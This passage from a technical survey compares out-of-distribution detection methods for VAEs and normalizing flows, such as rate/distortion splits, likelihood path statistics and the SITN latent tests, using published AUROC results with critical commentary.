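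Adding the rate and distortion can also hide a signal when the two don't cancel. If the rates stay the same but the distortion is 800 ± 40 for both groups, the rate's AUROC is still 0.9998, while the ELBO's is only 0.57, because the distortion ordinarily varies by much more than the 10-nat difference in rate. Image models are prone to this. A VAE that averages 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, like the one Xiao and colleagues used, needs about 8,800 nats per image, most of which usually encode pixel detail.

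An experiment in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, comes close to producing the cancellation on purpose. They trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on FashionMNIST and lowered the contrast of MNIST digits until their likelihoods matched those of the clothing images. A typicality test on batches of ten images had an AUROC of 1.000 on ordinary digits and 0.391 on the faded ones. A statistic that used only the latent codes scored 0.997 and 0.998. It fits a Gaussian with mean $\tilde\mu$ and covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ to the batch's codes and computes its divergence from the prior:

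$$\tfrac12\left(-\log|\tilde\Sigma|+\mathrm{Tr}(\tilde\Sigma)+\tilde\mu^\top\tilde\mu-m\right)$$

So the codes of the faded digits were clearly unusual, although their likelihoods were not. This does not prove that the rate of a single digit would have identified it as unusual, because the batch statistic estimates the divergence of the pooled codes from the prior, which depends on how codes cluster and correlate across images. Park and colleagues cite an identity in which the average rate over a dataset equals this divergence plus the information that codes carry about individual inputs.

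The codes do not always beat the likelihood. With a CIFAR-10 model and batches of 25 unaltered ImageNet32 images, the typicality test scored 0.998 and the code statistic 0.540. The code statistic may have scored lower because 25 codes are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for the model's 32 latent dimensions. With batches of 50, it reached 0.940.

### Measurements of single terms

The clearest figures for one VAE term used alone are for distortion. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a convolutional VAE on CIFAR-10 and flagged images that it reconstructed poorly:

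| OOD data | AUROC of distortion |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.176 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.523 |
| ImageNet32 | 0.724 |
| CelebA | 0.831 |

The SVHN result is close to the 0.193 that Xiao and colleagues measured for the likelihood of another CIFAR-10 VAE, as expected if distortion makes up most of the likelihood. Reversing the distortion would give 0.824 on SVHN but only 0.169 on CelebA. Reconstruction error is a popular anomaly score, but these figures are a good reason not to assume that anomalies always have higher error or always have lower error.

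Evidence on the rate is less direct. Morningstar and colleagues cite *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (2018), by Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, for the finding that the rate does reasonably well at detecting outliers and at defending against adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to fool a model. But the variational information bottleneck is a classifier. It encodes an image as a distribution over codes, as a VAE does, then predicts a label from the code instead of reconstructing the image. Training rewards correct labels and penalises the rate, so the code keeps what helps to tell the classes apart and can drop everything else. A VAE has to use its rate for whatever reduces pixel error, so a good result for the classifier's rate does not carry over to a VAE trained without labels.

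Park and colleagues compared a rate-based score with a VAE's reconstruction error. For each of the ten classes in a dataset, they trained on that class alone and treated the other nine as anomalies. The averages over ten classes were:

| Dataset | Reconstruction error of a VAE | Rate-based score | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.901 | 0.947 | 0.935 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.869 | 0.915 | 0.914 |
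| CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.617 |

On CIFAR-10, reconstruction error fell below 0.5 when the normal class was automobiles, horses or trucks. The rate-based score was above 0.5 for every class, though only slightly for some.

However, Park and colleagues compute the rate in this comparison with an encoder alone, rather than a VAE. They train the encoder only to minimise the rate, which means giving every training image the same distribution over codes, the prior. A new image scores highly if the encoder gives it a distribution far from the prior. They also run the encoder 20 times with dropout, which randomly switches off half of the units it applies to, and average the rates, so that disagreement between runs raises the score. In their ablation, dropout improved the AUROC on all three datasets. The method closely resembles Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to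 one fixed point, and the two perform similarly.

They justify dropping the decoder by claiming that the distortion becomes constant once the code carries no information. This is false for individual inputs, because a decoder that ignores the code still gives some images a higher density than others. In a true VAE with a rate of zero for every image, the ELBO would equal minus the distortion, so all of the signal would come from the distortion. The results support training an encoder as an anomaly detector, but they provide little evidence about the rate of a VAE.

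For ordinary VAEs trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Morningstar and colleagues plotted histograms of the rate, its two parts, the distortion and a 16-sample estimate of the likelihood, for test images and several OOD datasets. With the MNIST model, the likelihood was enough to separate the OOD data. With the FashionMNIST model, the likelihoods of test and OOD images often overlapped strongly, and the researchers judged statistics such as the rate "much more informative".

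Their AUROCs make the overlap look less serious. The FashionMNIST model's likelihood scored 0.931 against MNIST and at least 0.995 against Omniglot and two kinds of random noise, and did poorly only on clothing images flipped horizontally (0.658) or vertically (0.702). They published no AUROC for the rate alone, so the size of its advantage is unknown. The histograms are still the most direct evidence that the rate of an unsupervised VAE can separate data whose likelihoods overlap, but they come from one small model per dataset.

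### The likelihood path method

In *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, Huang, He and Lui (2024) make the fullest case for keeping the terms separate. A network has too many internal values to use them all, and second-stage densities work less well in high dimensions, but a careless selection may leave out the values that matter. They therefore propose using the intermediate quantities from the likelihood calculation as the statistics.

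In a Gaussian VAE, the encoder outputs a mean and standard deviation for the code, and the decoder outputs a mean and standard deviation for the image. These parameters completely specify the encoder's and decoder's distributions. Huang and colleagues call them minimal sufficient statistics, meaning the shortest summary that keeps everything relevant to a given question. They then cite the likelihood principle, by which the likelihood function contains all the evidence that data provide about a model's parameters, and conclude that the network's other internal values are irrelevant to OOD detection.

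This conclusion is too strong. A summary is sufficient only for a particular question, and here that question is which Gaussian the network has output, not where the image came from. Two images with the same code distribution get the same decoder outputs, even if only one of them matches its reconstruction, so the four quantities can't determine the reconstruction error without the image itself. The argument is still a sensible guide to which quantities to examine.

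Huang and colleagues sort OOD images into four cases by whether an image's code overlaps with ID codes and whether the decoder reconstructs the image well.

| Case | Code | Reconstruction | What should detect the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | among ID codes | good | neither term easily |
| 2 | away from ID codes | good | the code |
| 3 | among ID codes | poor | the reconstruction error |
| 4 | away from ID codes | poor | either |

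Their theorem gives conditions under which case 1 cannot happen. It assumes that ID and OOD images lie at least a distance $d$ apart, after setting aside a small fraction of unlikely images, and that the VAE reconstructs every ID image to within a distance $r < d/2$. It also assumes that either the encoder never maps distant images to nearby codes or the decoder never maps nearby codes to very different images. An OOD image then has a code far from the ID codes, a large reconstruction error, or both.

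The core of the proof is the triangle inequality. Suppose the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. One can travel from an ID image to its reconstruction, on to the reconstruction of the OOD image, and from there to the OOD image itself. These three steps must cover at least $d$, so

$$\|x_{\text{OOD}}-\hat x_{\text{OOD}}\|\;\ge\;d-r-L\,\|z_{\text{OOD}}-z_{\text{ID}}\|$$

With $d=10$, $r=1$ and $L=2$, an OOD image whose code is 1 unit from an ID code has a reconstruction error of at least 7, while no ID image has an error above 1.

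The weak point is $L$, because if it were 20, the right-hand side would be −11 and the inequality would guarantee nothing. Huang and colleagues concede that such constants are difficult to check, and they don't estimate them for any trained model. The theorem also states that the codes' means and standard deviations each differ by a minimum amount, but the proof establishes this only for the two taken together. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why the two clues complement each other, not as a guarantee that any particular detector works.

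### Three norms in place of the ELBO

For practical use, Huang and colleagues reduce the quantities to three numbers:

$$u(x)=\|x-\hat x\|,\qquad v(x)=\|\mu(x)\|,\qquad w(x)=\|\sigma(x)\|$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction from the mean code, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation. So $u$ is the reconstruction error, $v$ is the code's distance from the origin and $w$ is the spread of the encoder's distribution. These three statistics are close to the ELBO, as the formulas above show. If the decoder's noise is fixed, $u^2$ is proportional to the distortion, apart from a constant and the effect of sampling codes. The cross-entropy with the prior is $(v^2+w^2)/2$ plus a constant. The posterior entropy is the only ELBO term they do not capture, because it depends on the logarithms of the individual $\sigma_j$, which $w$ does not determine.

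The theorem concerns the distance from an OOD code to ID codes, and $v$ is an easily computed substitute for that distance. ID codes tend to lie on a shell around the origin, so a code whose norm differs from the shell's radius must be some distance from them. But two codes with the same norm can also be far apart. In two dimensions, $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ have the same norm but are 6 units apart. $v$ therefore can't be used to detect OOD images whose codes lie on the shell in an unusual direction.

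Huang and colleagues combine the three statistics using COPOD, an outlier detector that scores how far each statistic lies in the tails of its training distribution. They first transform the statistics to look Gaussian and remove the correlations between them. They use the same small VAE as Xiao and colleagues.

| Dataset pair | ELBO, one-sided | $u$, $v$ and $w$ together |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.08 | 0.99 |
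| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 to its vertical flips | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST to its vertical flips | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| MNIST to its vertical flips | 0.60 | 0.87 |

These are the best test AUROCs from their experiments, and they describe reporting the best result as the convention in earlier work. They tried ten latent sizes from 1 to 10,000, variants of the training objective and more than one type of decoder. Picking the best result requires the OOD test data, so the figures are an upper estimate of the method's performance and can't be compared fairly with those of detectors that had no such choice. The gap between 0.08 and 0.99 is far too large for selection to explain, but much of it comes from replacing a one-sided rule with a second-stage density, since simply reversing the ELBO's ranking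 would give 0.92.

A better test of the terms is to give each one the same treatment. With COPOD fitted to one statistic at a time on the CIFAR-10 model, the AUROCs were:

| Statistics | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| $v$ | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| $w$ | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| $u$ and $w$ | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| $v$ and $w$ | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| all three | 0.99 | 0.62 |

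Each of the three statistics alone detects most SVHN house numbers, but none detects CIFAR-100 images well. Combining them helps a little, though part of the improvement may come from a change of norm. The final method replaces the usual Euclidean norm with two others, one sensitive to how many entries are large and one to the size of the largest entries. With Euclidean norms, the three statistics together scored 0.96 on SVHN and 0.60 on CIFAR-100, hardly better than $u$ alone in the table.

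Huang and colleagues also tested the four cases by grouping images according to their values of $u$ and $v$, again applying COPOD to every statistic.

| Case | $v$ | $u$ | ELBO | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, both overlap | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 2, code separate | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3, reconstruction separate | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, both separate | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

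In case 1, the ELBO falls between $v$ and $u$, as it would if adding the terms diluted the better one. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of cancellation, and it is some of the best available, since all four columns use the same second stage. But the theory does not fit the table well. In case 2, the code should provide the signal and the reconstruction should not, yet $v$ scored 0.74 and $u$ scored 0.98. Detection should be nearly impossible in case 1, yet $u$ alone reached 0.93. The boundaries between cases depend on where the ID and OOD values peak, and Huang and colleagues note that a stricter definition of overlap would make case 1 harder. The cases seem too loosely defined to show which term detects which images.

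### Latent size, beta, the prior and the decoder

The same statistic can point in different directions in two VAEs trained on the same data. Huang and colleagues measured the AUROC of raw $v$, with larger norms counted as more suspicious, for eight latent sizes:

| Latent dimensions | AUROC of $v$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 3,096 | 0.76 |
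| 5,000 | 0.59 |

With 100 dimensions, OOD codes are usually closer to the origin than ID codes, and reversing the score would give 0.78, but with 3,096 dimensions they are usually further away. No trend would let a developer predict the direction, but a second-stage density can be used without knowing it, which is how $v$ could reach 0.94 on SVHN in the earlier table.

Morningstar and colleagues used only two latent dimensions. Larger latent spaces raised the likelihood but made the competing detectors, which all rely on it, substantially worse. Their own joint score barely changed.

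The theorem of Huang and colleagues suggests a large latent space for the encoder, to keep OOD codes away from ID codes, and a small one for the decoder, to stop it from reproducing unfamiliar images. They therefore paired two VAEs, taking $u$ from a model with 1 to 5 latent dimensions and $v$ and $w$ from one with at least 3,096. On vertically flipped CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.65. It did not change on CIFAR-100, and it fell from 1.00 to 0.95 on FashionMNIST to MNIST and from 0.99 to 0.96 on SVHN to CIFAR-10. A second model doubles the training computation for little or no benefit.

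Another setting is $\beta$, a weight on the rate in the training objective, which becomes distortion $+\;\beta\,\times$ rate. An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$. If the decoder has Gaussian noise of fixed variance $s^2$, raising $\beta$ has the same effect on the trained networks as using a noise variance of $\beta s^2$. The linear VAE again shows the consequence. The code keeps a direction of variation only if the data's variance along it exceeds $\beta s^2$. Take $s^2=1$ and data with variances of 9 and 3 along two directions:

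| $\beta$ | Directions that the code keeps | Where an unusual value in the second direction appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | mainly the rate |
| 4 | the first | the distortion |
| 10 | neither | the distortion |

So $\beta$ can move a signal between rate and distortion without changing the data. Park and colleagues found on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 that the rate fell as they raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10, while low values of $\beta$ increased the sum of rate and distortion. They did not run a detector at each setting, so how much the AUROC of each term changes is an open question.

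Morningstar and colleagues started training with $\beta$ at 100 and halved it every three epochs (passes through the data). They say this ties the codes more firmly to the prior and makes outlier detection more reliable, but they report no comparison with ordinary training.

Their prior was also unusual, a trainable mixture of 200 Gaussians rather than a single Gaussian. Under such a prior, a code is probable if it lies near any of the 200 centres, wherever they are. The cross-entropy still measures how improbable the code is, but the code's distance from the origin no longer does. This would remove the justification for a detector built on $v$, but not for one built on the rate.

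The decoder determines what counts as a large reconstruction error. With fixed Gaussian noise, halving $s$ quadruples the weight of every squared pixel error, so the distortion can dominate the ELBO just because the developer chose a small $s$. The form of the distribution matters too. Morningstar and colleagues used a Bernoulli decoder for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. For FashionMNIST they switched to a distribution that handles mid-grey pixels better, because the Bernoulli struggled with small variations there. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, however, a decoder over discrete pixel values worked about as well as a Gaussian one.

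### Codes at several levels

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent codes. The layers nearest the image ($z_1$, $z_2$, …) mostly describe local detail, and the higher ones describe larger structure. Local detail accounts for most of the likelihood but differs little between kinds of image, so the signal useful for detecting out-of-distribution images may be in the higher codes. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues isolate this signal in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) by comparing two lower bounds on the same log-likelihood.

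The ordinary ELBO, $\mathcal L$, takes the codes at every level from the encoder. The other bound, $\mathcal L^{>k}$, takes only the codes above level $k$ from the encoder, and the model generates the lower codes from these without using the image again. The score is $\mathcal L-\mathcal L^{>k}$, and a high value suggests that the image is out of distribution. If the image resembles the training data, the higher codes should be enough for the model to generate plausible detail, so the bound should fall relatively little. If it doesn't, the model generates the wrong detail and the bound should fall further.

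Write $q$ for the encoder's distribution over all the codes and $r_k$ for the mixed distribution, with higher codes from the encoder and lower codes from the model. Each bound equals $\log p(x)$ minus a divergence from the true posterior, so

$$\mathcal L-\mathcal L^{>k}=\mathrm{KL}\big(r_k\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

The likelihood cancels out, as in likelihood regret. The score measures how much worse the description of the codes becomes when the lower levels no longer depend on the image.

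In the comparison that Huang and colleagues compiled, hierarchical models scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.98 on FashionMNIST to MNIST, about the same as regret. They also scored 0.99 on SVHN to CIFAR-10, where the plain likelihood already works, so this score did not need its direction reversed when the datasets swapped roles. The score requires choosing $k$. If $k$ is too low, the model regenerates only the finest detail and the two bounds may barely differ. If $k$ is too high, the remaining codes may describe even ID images too vaguely, and the bound falls for all images.

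## Latent density and log-determinant in flow models

On a plot of a flow's latent log-density against its log-determinant, inputs of equal likelihood lie on lines of slope −1. A one-sided likelihood rule flags every input below one such line, while a typicality rule accepts only inputs between two of them. The strip between the two lines is infinitely long, so an input can gain any amount of latent log-density, lose the same amount of log-determinant, and still be accepted.

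Morningstar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which the OOD inputs form a cluster further along the strip from the ID inputs. Both likelihood rules accept the OOD cluster. A detector that scores the two terms separately limits the strip at both ends and separates the two clusters almost perfectly.

They found a real case in a Glow trained on CelebA, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. When plotted by latent density and log-determinant, the CIFAR-10 photographs lie noticeably apart from the faces, but mostly along lines of equal likelihood. The likelihood has an AUROC of 0.404, and a typicality rule has 0.634. Their detector DoSE, which also uses the separate terms, reaches 0.861 or 0.949 depending on its second-stage density. In this case the model did contain a strong signal, which was hidden by adding the two terms together, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues had blamed failures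 on this pair on deep generative models themselves.

This cancellation does not always occur with the same two datasets. In Kim and colleagues' Glow, also trained on CelebA, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.748 against CIFAR-10. With a continuous flow, Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.728 for the likelihood and 0.717 for DoSE. Differences in image preparation may explain part of the disagreement, but how the likelihood divides between latent density and log-determinant also depends on the flow.

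### How one density can divide in different ways

Le Lan and Dinh describe a change of coordinates that makes any density uniform. Used as a flow with a uniform base, it fits the data exactly, and all the variation in its likelihood comes from the log-determinant. If the data are standard Gaussian, a flow with a Gaussian base can instead fit them exactly with the identity map, in which case all the variation comes from the latent density.

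In two or more dimensions, the division of the log-likelihood between latent log-density and log-determinant can vary even when the base distribution stays the same. For example, applying the Gaussian distribution function, $\Phi$, to each coordinate of two-dimensional standard Gaussian data spreads the points evenly over a unit square. Stirring a disc inside the square without changing any areas, then applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to each coordinate, gives a standard Gaussian again, so a flow that includes these steps fits the data as well as the identity map. If the stirring carries the point (0.55, 0.75) to (0.95, 0.75), the latent log-density of the corresponding input falls from −2.07 to −3.42 and its log-determinant rises from 0 to 1.35, leaving its likelihood unchanged.

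Maximum likelihood training optimizes only the sum of the latent log-density and the log-determinant, so the split between them depends on the architecture and the course of training. Some architectures fix the split completely, such as NICE, whose log-determinant is the same for every input.

### Image complexity and distance from the origin

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) compared five flow architectures in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*. The log-determinant varies between images in Glow and in two residual flows, iResNet and ResFlow, whose layers each add a limited correction to their input. It is constant in a modified Glow and in IDF, which maps integers to integers.

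They trained the flows on CIFAR-10 and scored two sets of images whose complexity they controlled. One set was random noise averaged over blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels. The other was 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images, which they simplified by averaging or complicated by adding patches of weak noise. They measured complexity by file size after JPEG2000 compression.

In all five flows and on both sets, simpler images had shorter latent vectors and therefore higher latent densities. In the three flows where the log-determinant can vary, it was also higher for simpler images. These two increases add up, so simplifying an image moves it across the lines of equal likelihood. This agrees with Serrà and colleagues, who found that likelihood is closely related to file size.

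The explanation that Osada and colleagues propose starts from a small region of latent space around an image's latent vector $z$. Let $x'$ be the images that the flow decodes from this region, and let $B$ be the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $z$. If the flow stretches distances there by at most a factor $L$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{L^2}\big(1-P(B)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

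For Glow, they found that the right-hand side grows roughly exponentially with the complexity of $x$. It is small around a simple image, so either $L$ or $P(B)$ must be large. A large $L$ allows a large log-determinant. They take a large $P(B)$ to mean that $z$ lies near the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest.

This last step is weak because, in 3,072 dimensions, a small ball contains almost none of the Gaussian's probability wherever it lies, so moving $z$ towards the origin hardly changes the left-hand side. Extra stretching could satisfy the inequality without moving $z$ at all, so the measurements are much better evidence than the derivation.

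Osada and colleagues report that the latent density responded to complexity most weakly in Glow, more strongly in the residual flows, and most strongly in the two flows with a constant log-determinant. In those two flows, any change in likelihood must come from the latent density.

They also tested a typicality rule that scores an image by the length of its latent vector, using $\big|\,\|z\|-\sqrt{D}\,\big|$, where $\sqrt D$ is about 55.4 for images of this size. The rule failed with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 because the latent vectors of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN had lengths close to that value. They suggest that SVHN images' unfamiliarity moves their latent vectors away from the origin, while their simplicity moves them closer, and the two effects happen to cancel. This may be right, but we can't observe where the vectors would be without the effect of simplicity.

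Osada and colleagues conclude that the latent density is untrustworthy, yet their own detector relies on it. They fit a mixture of three Gaussians to the complexity and latent log-density of 1,024 training images, and flag inputs that are improbable under the mixture. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | SVHN | CelebA | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent length, typicality rule | 0.479 | 0.895 | 0.846 |
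| Likelihood corrected for file size | 0.941 | 0.528 | 0.360 |
| Complexity and latent density, Glow | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.886 |
| Complexity and latent density, ResFlow | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.935 |
| Complexity and latent density, iResNet | 0.875 | 0.623 | 0.620 |

Complexity alone cannot separate CelebA from CIFAR-10, and latent density alone cannot separate SVHN from CIFAR-10, but using the two measures together separates both datasets from CIFAR-10. So latent density carries a signal that a rule based only on its value can miss.

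The choice of flow still matters a lot. On noise averaged over 4 × 4 pixel blocks, the iResNet version scored 0.108. Osada and colleagues left out the log-determinant partly because it depends on the architecture, but the latent density evidently does too. They also chose these three flows after plotting SVHN and CelebA images, which a developer without OOD data could not do.

### What the length of a latent vector leaves out

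Under a standard Gaussian base, the latent density depends only on the length of $z$, so it reduces thousands of coordinates to one number. In 3,072 dimensions, a vector with half its coordinates equal to 1 and the other half equal to −1 has exactly the typical length, though no Gaussian sample looks like it. Sorting the coordinates of a Gaussian sample from smallest to largest preserves its length but turns noise into a smoothly increasing sequence.

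Zhang and colleagues, who faded the MNIST digits in the experiment described in the previous section, trained a Glow model on FashionMNIST and computed latent vectors for OOD images. When they rescaled each vector to the typical length and decoded it, the resulting image still resembled the original. An image can therefore be clearly OOD even when its latent vector has a typical length, and the information about what the image shows must lie largely in the vector's direction.

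Their detector looks for this information in batches. An invertible transformation does not change the KL divergence between two distributions. If OOD images come from a distribution far from the training distribution, their latent vectors must, as a group, be equally far from those of ID images, which a well-trained flow brings close to the base. The divergence from the base has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_Z\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_Z\,\Big\|\,\prod_i p_{Z_i}\Big)+\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{Z_i}\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)$$

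The first part measures dependence between the coordinates, and the second measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. With the FashionMNIST flow, the latent coordinates of MNIST and NotMNIST images were more strongly correlated than those of clothing images. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the latent vectors of NotMNIST letters under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Samples from this Gaussian decoded to blurred images that looked like the letters, so the mean and covariance of a batch's latent vectors contain considerable information about its source.

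A single image provides only one latent vector, which is not enough to estimate a covariance matrix. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut the vector into shorter pieces and treat them as separate samples. This is valid under a standard Gaussian because its coordinates are independent and identically distributed.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding*, Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2024) also test batches, using separate statistics for the length, direction and covariance of the latent vectors. For each statistic, they construct the maximum-entropy distribution that matches its value in the batch. They flag the batch if these distributions, combined, encode it in fewer bits than the base distribution does.

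Abolfazli and colleagues also derive the smallest deviation a statistic can detect in large batches. It is inversely proportional to the batch size and proportional to the gap between two quantiles of a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of values in the statistic. For a detection rate of 95% with 5% false alarms, the gap is 3.8 for $k=1$, 14.4 for $k=10$ and 46.4 for $k=100$. For large $k$, this growth is closer to a square root than to the nearly linear growth they describe. Statistics with many values are therefore worse at detecting small deviations, and a full covariance matrix in 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million values. For this reason, Abolfazli and colleagues combine simple and complex statistics, with a penalty on the complex ones.

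### Signal in the Noise

Bomatter and colleagues split the latent vector all the way into single coordinates. If a flow were perfect, the 3,072 coordinates of an ID image's latent vector would look like independent draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. A single image would then provide a large sample that ordinary statistical tests can check. Their detector, Signal in the Noise (SITN), tests the two properties in Zhang and colleagues' decomposition.

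The model is a continuous flow trained by flow matching. During training, the network sees points on the straight line between a noise sample and an image, and learns to predict the velocity along that line. To score an image, SITN runs the flow backwards from the image to its latent vector $z$. It does not need the log-determinant, so it requires less computation than a likelihood.

The first test uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to compare the coordinates with a standard Gaussian. With the coordinates sorted so that $z_{(1)}\le\dots\le z_{(D)}$, it equals

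$$S_{\mathrm{AD}}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi\big(z_{(i)}\big)+\ln\Big(1-\Phi\big(z_{(D+1-i)}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The statistic is high when the distribution of the coordinates has the wrong mean, variance or shape. It cannot detect anything unusual about the order of the coordinates because it sorts them first.

The second test looks for patterns in that order. SITN computes the power spectrum of $z$, which gives the strength of each frequency, and divides the standard deviation of these powers by their mean:

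$$S_{\mathrm{CV}}=\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{PSD}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{PSD}}}$$

For independent Gaussian noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio is about 1. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies and raises the ratio. Doubling every coordinate doesn't change the ratio, but the Anderson–Darling statistic detects the change in scale. The artificial vector of 1s and −1s above fails the Anderson–Darling test, and the sorted Gaussian sample fails the ratio test. Both tests can miss dependence that produces no correlation between coordinates.

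SITN then converts each statistic to a quantile, the fraction of held-out ID images with an equal or lower value, and takes the larger of the two:

$$S_{\mathrm{SITN}}=\max\Big(\hat F_{\mathrm{AD}}(S_{\mathrm{AD}}),\;\hat F_{\mathrm{CV}}(S_{\mathrm{CV}})\Big)$$

An image whose quantiles are 0.97 and 0.60 scores 0.97, the larger of the two. This rule requires statistics whose high values are suspicious whatever the OOD data. Both tests qualify because they measure departure from a known distribution. Bomatter and colleagues point out that the rule would not work for DoSE's statistics, for which neither high nor low values are consistently suspicious.

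The larger of two quantiles is not itself a quantile. If the two were independent, 9.75% of ID images would score above 0.95. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use half of the held-out images to estimate the two quantile functions and the other half to learn how their maximum is distributed. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and $n$ held-out images, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate is at most

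$$\alpha+4\sqrt{\frac1n\log\frac4\delta}+\sqrt{\frac1n\log\frac2\delta}$$

With 5,000 held-out images, a 5% target and $\delta=0.05$, the bound guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below about 20%, although the observed rates on CIFAR-10 test images were close to the targets. The middle term seems unnecessary, because once the first half of the images has fixed the score, only the second half affects the threshold. Without that term, the bound falls to about 7.7%. A developer could calibrate the likelihood or any other statistic the same way, so controlling false alarms is not a reason to prefer SITN.

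Both tests depend on the particular flow. Applying one randomly chosen rotation to every latent vector would leave the likelihoods, latent densities and log-determinants unchanged. But it would scatter any leftover pattern across all the coordinates, so almost any vector of typical length would then pass both tests. SITN works because the trained network's latent coordinates still correspond to positions in the image, so any pattern the flow fails to turn into noise remains visible.

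### Results on continuous flows

Bomatter and colleagues trained one continuous flow on each of three datasets and computed every statistic from the same flows, except that WAIC also required four more models per dataset. To avoid blur, they shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | File-size correction | WAIC | SITN |
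|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

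SITN has the highest score on five of the six pairs, and the likelihood is ahead by 0.003 on the sixth. Even with its direction reversed, the likelihood would score 0.895 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.821 on CelebA to SVHN, both below SITN. The latent vector therefore contains information that the likelihood lacks. SITN's 0.671 on CIFAR-10 to CelebA is weak, though it is still the highest score on that pair.

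Most of SITN's gain over DoSE comes from its new statistics, not from how it combines them. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, DoSE got 0.802, and SITN got 0.946 by taking the maximum of the quantiles. When Bomatter and colleagues scored SITN's two statistics with DoSE's kernel density method instead, they got 0.915.

The WAIC results add to earlier doubts about it. The variance between the five continuous flows was about the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, so it barely helped distinguish them. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that flow matching produces more stable likelihoods than the Glow models in the original WAIC work.

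They also tested the CIFAR-10 flow on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of test images with 19 kinds of corruption. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.78 for DoSE and 0.85 for SITN. SITN was much better than DoSE at detecting JPEG artefacts (0.97 against 0.65) and pixelation (0.95 against 0.59). DoSE was better on seven corruptions, including reduced contrast (0.70 against 0.60) and Gaussian noise (1.00 against 0.91). Of SITN's two parts, the Anderson–Darling statistic was more sensitive to brightness, and the power spectrum to motion blur and pixelation.

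### Complexity bias

An AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide errors among the images a method ranks as most suspicious. Bomatter and colleagues examined each method's top 150, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. All 150 images ranked highest by likelihood were from CIFAR-10, as were most of those ranked highest by typicality and DoSE. Most of those ranked highest by SITN were SVHN images.

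This matters for a developer who can tolerate few false alarms. If DoSE's threshold flagged only those 150 images, it would falsely flag at least 0.75% of the CIFAR-10 test images and catch fewer than 0.3% of the house numbers, even though DoSE's AUROC is 0.802.

The cause is the wide range of likelihoods within CIFAR-10, which in this comparison contains both the most likely and the least likely images. A typicality rule flags CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds because their likelihoods are unusually high. DoSE does the same to some extent because likelihood is one of its statistics. Bomatter and colleagues plotted scores on CIFAR-10 images against PNG file size, a measure of complexity. The likelihood, typicality and DoSE scores all depended strongly on complexity, while the SITN scores did not.

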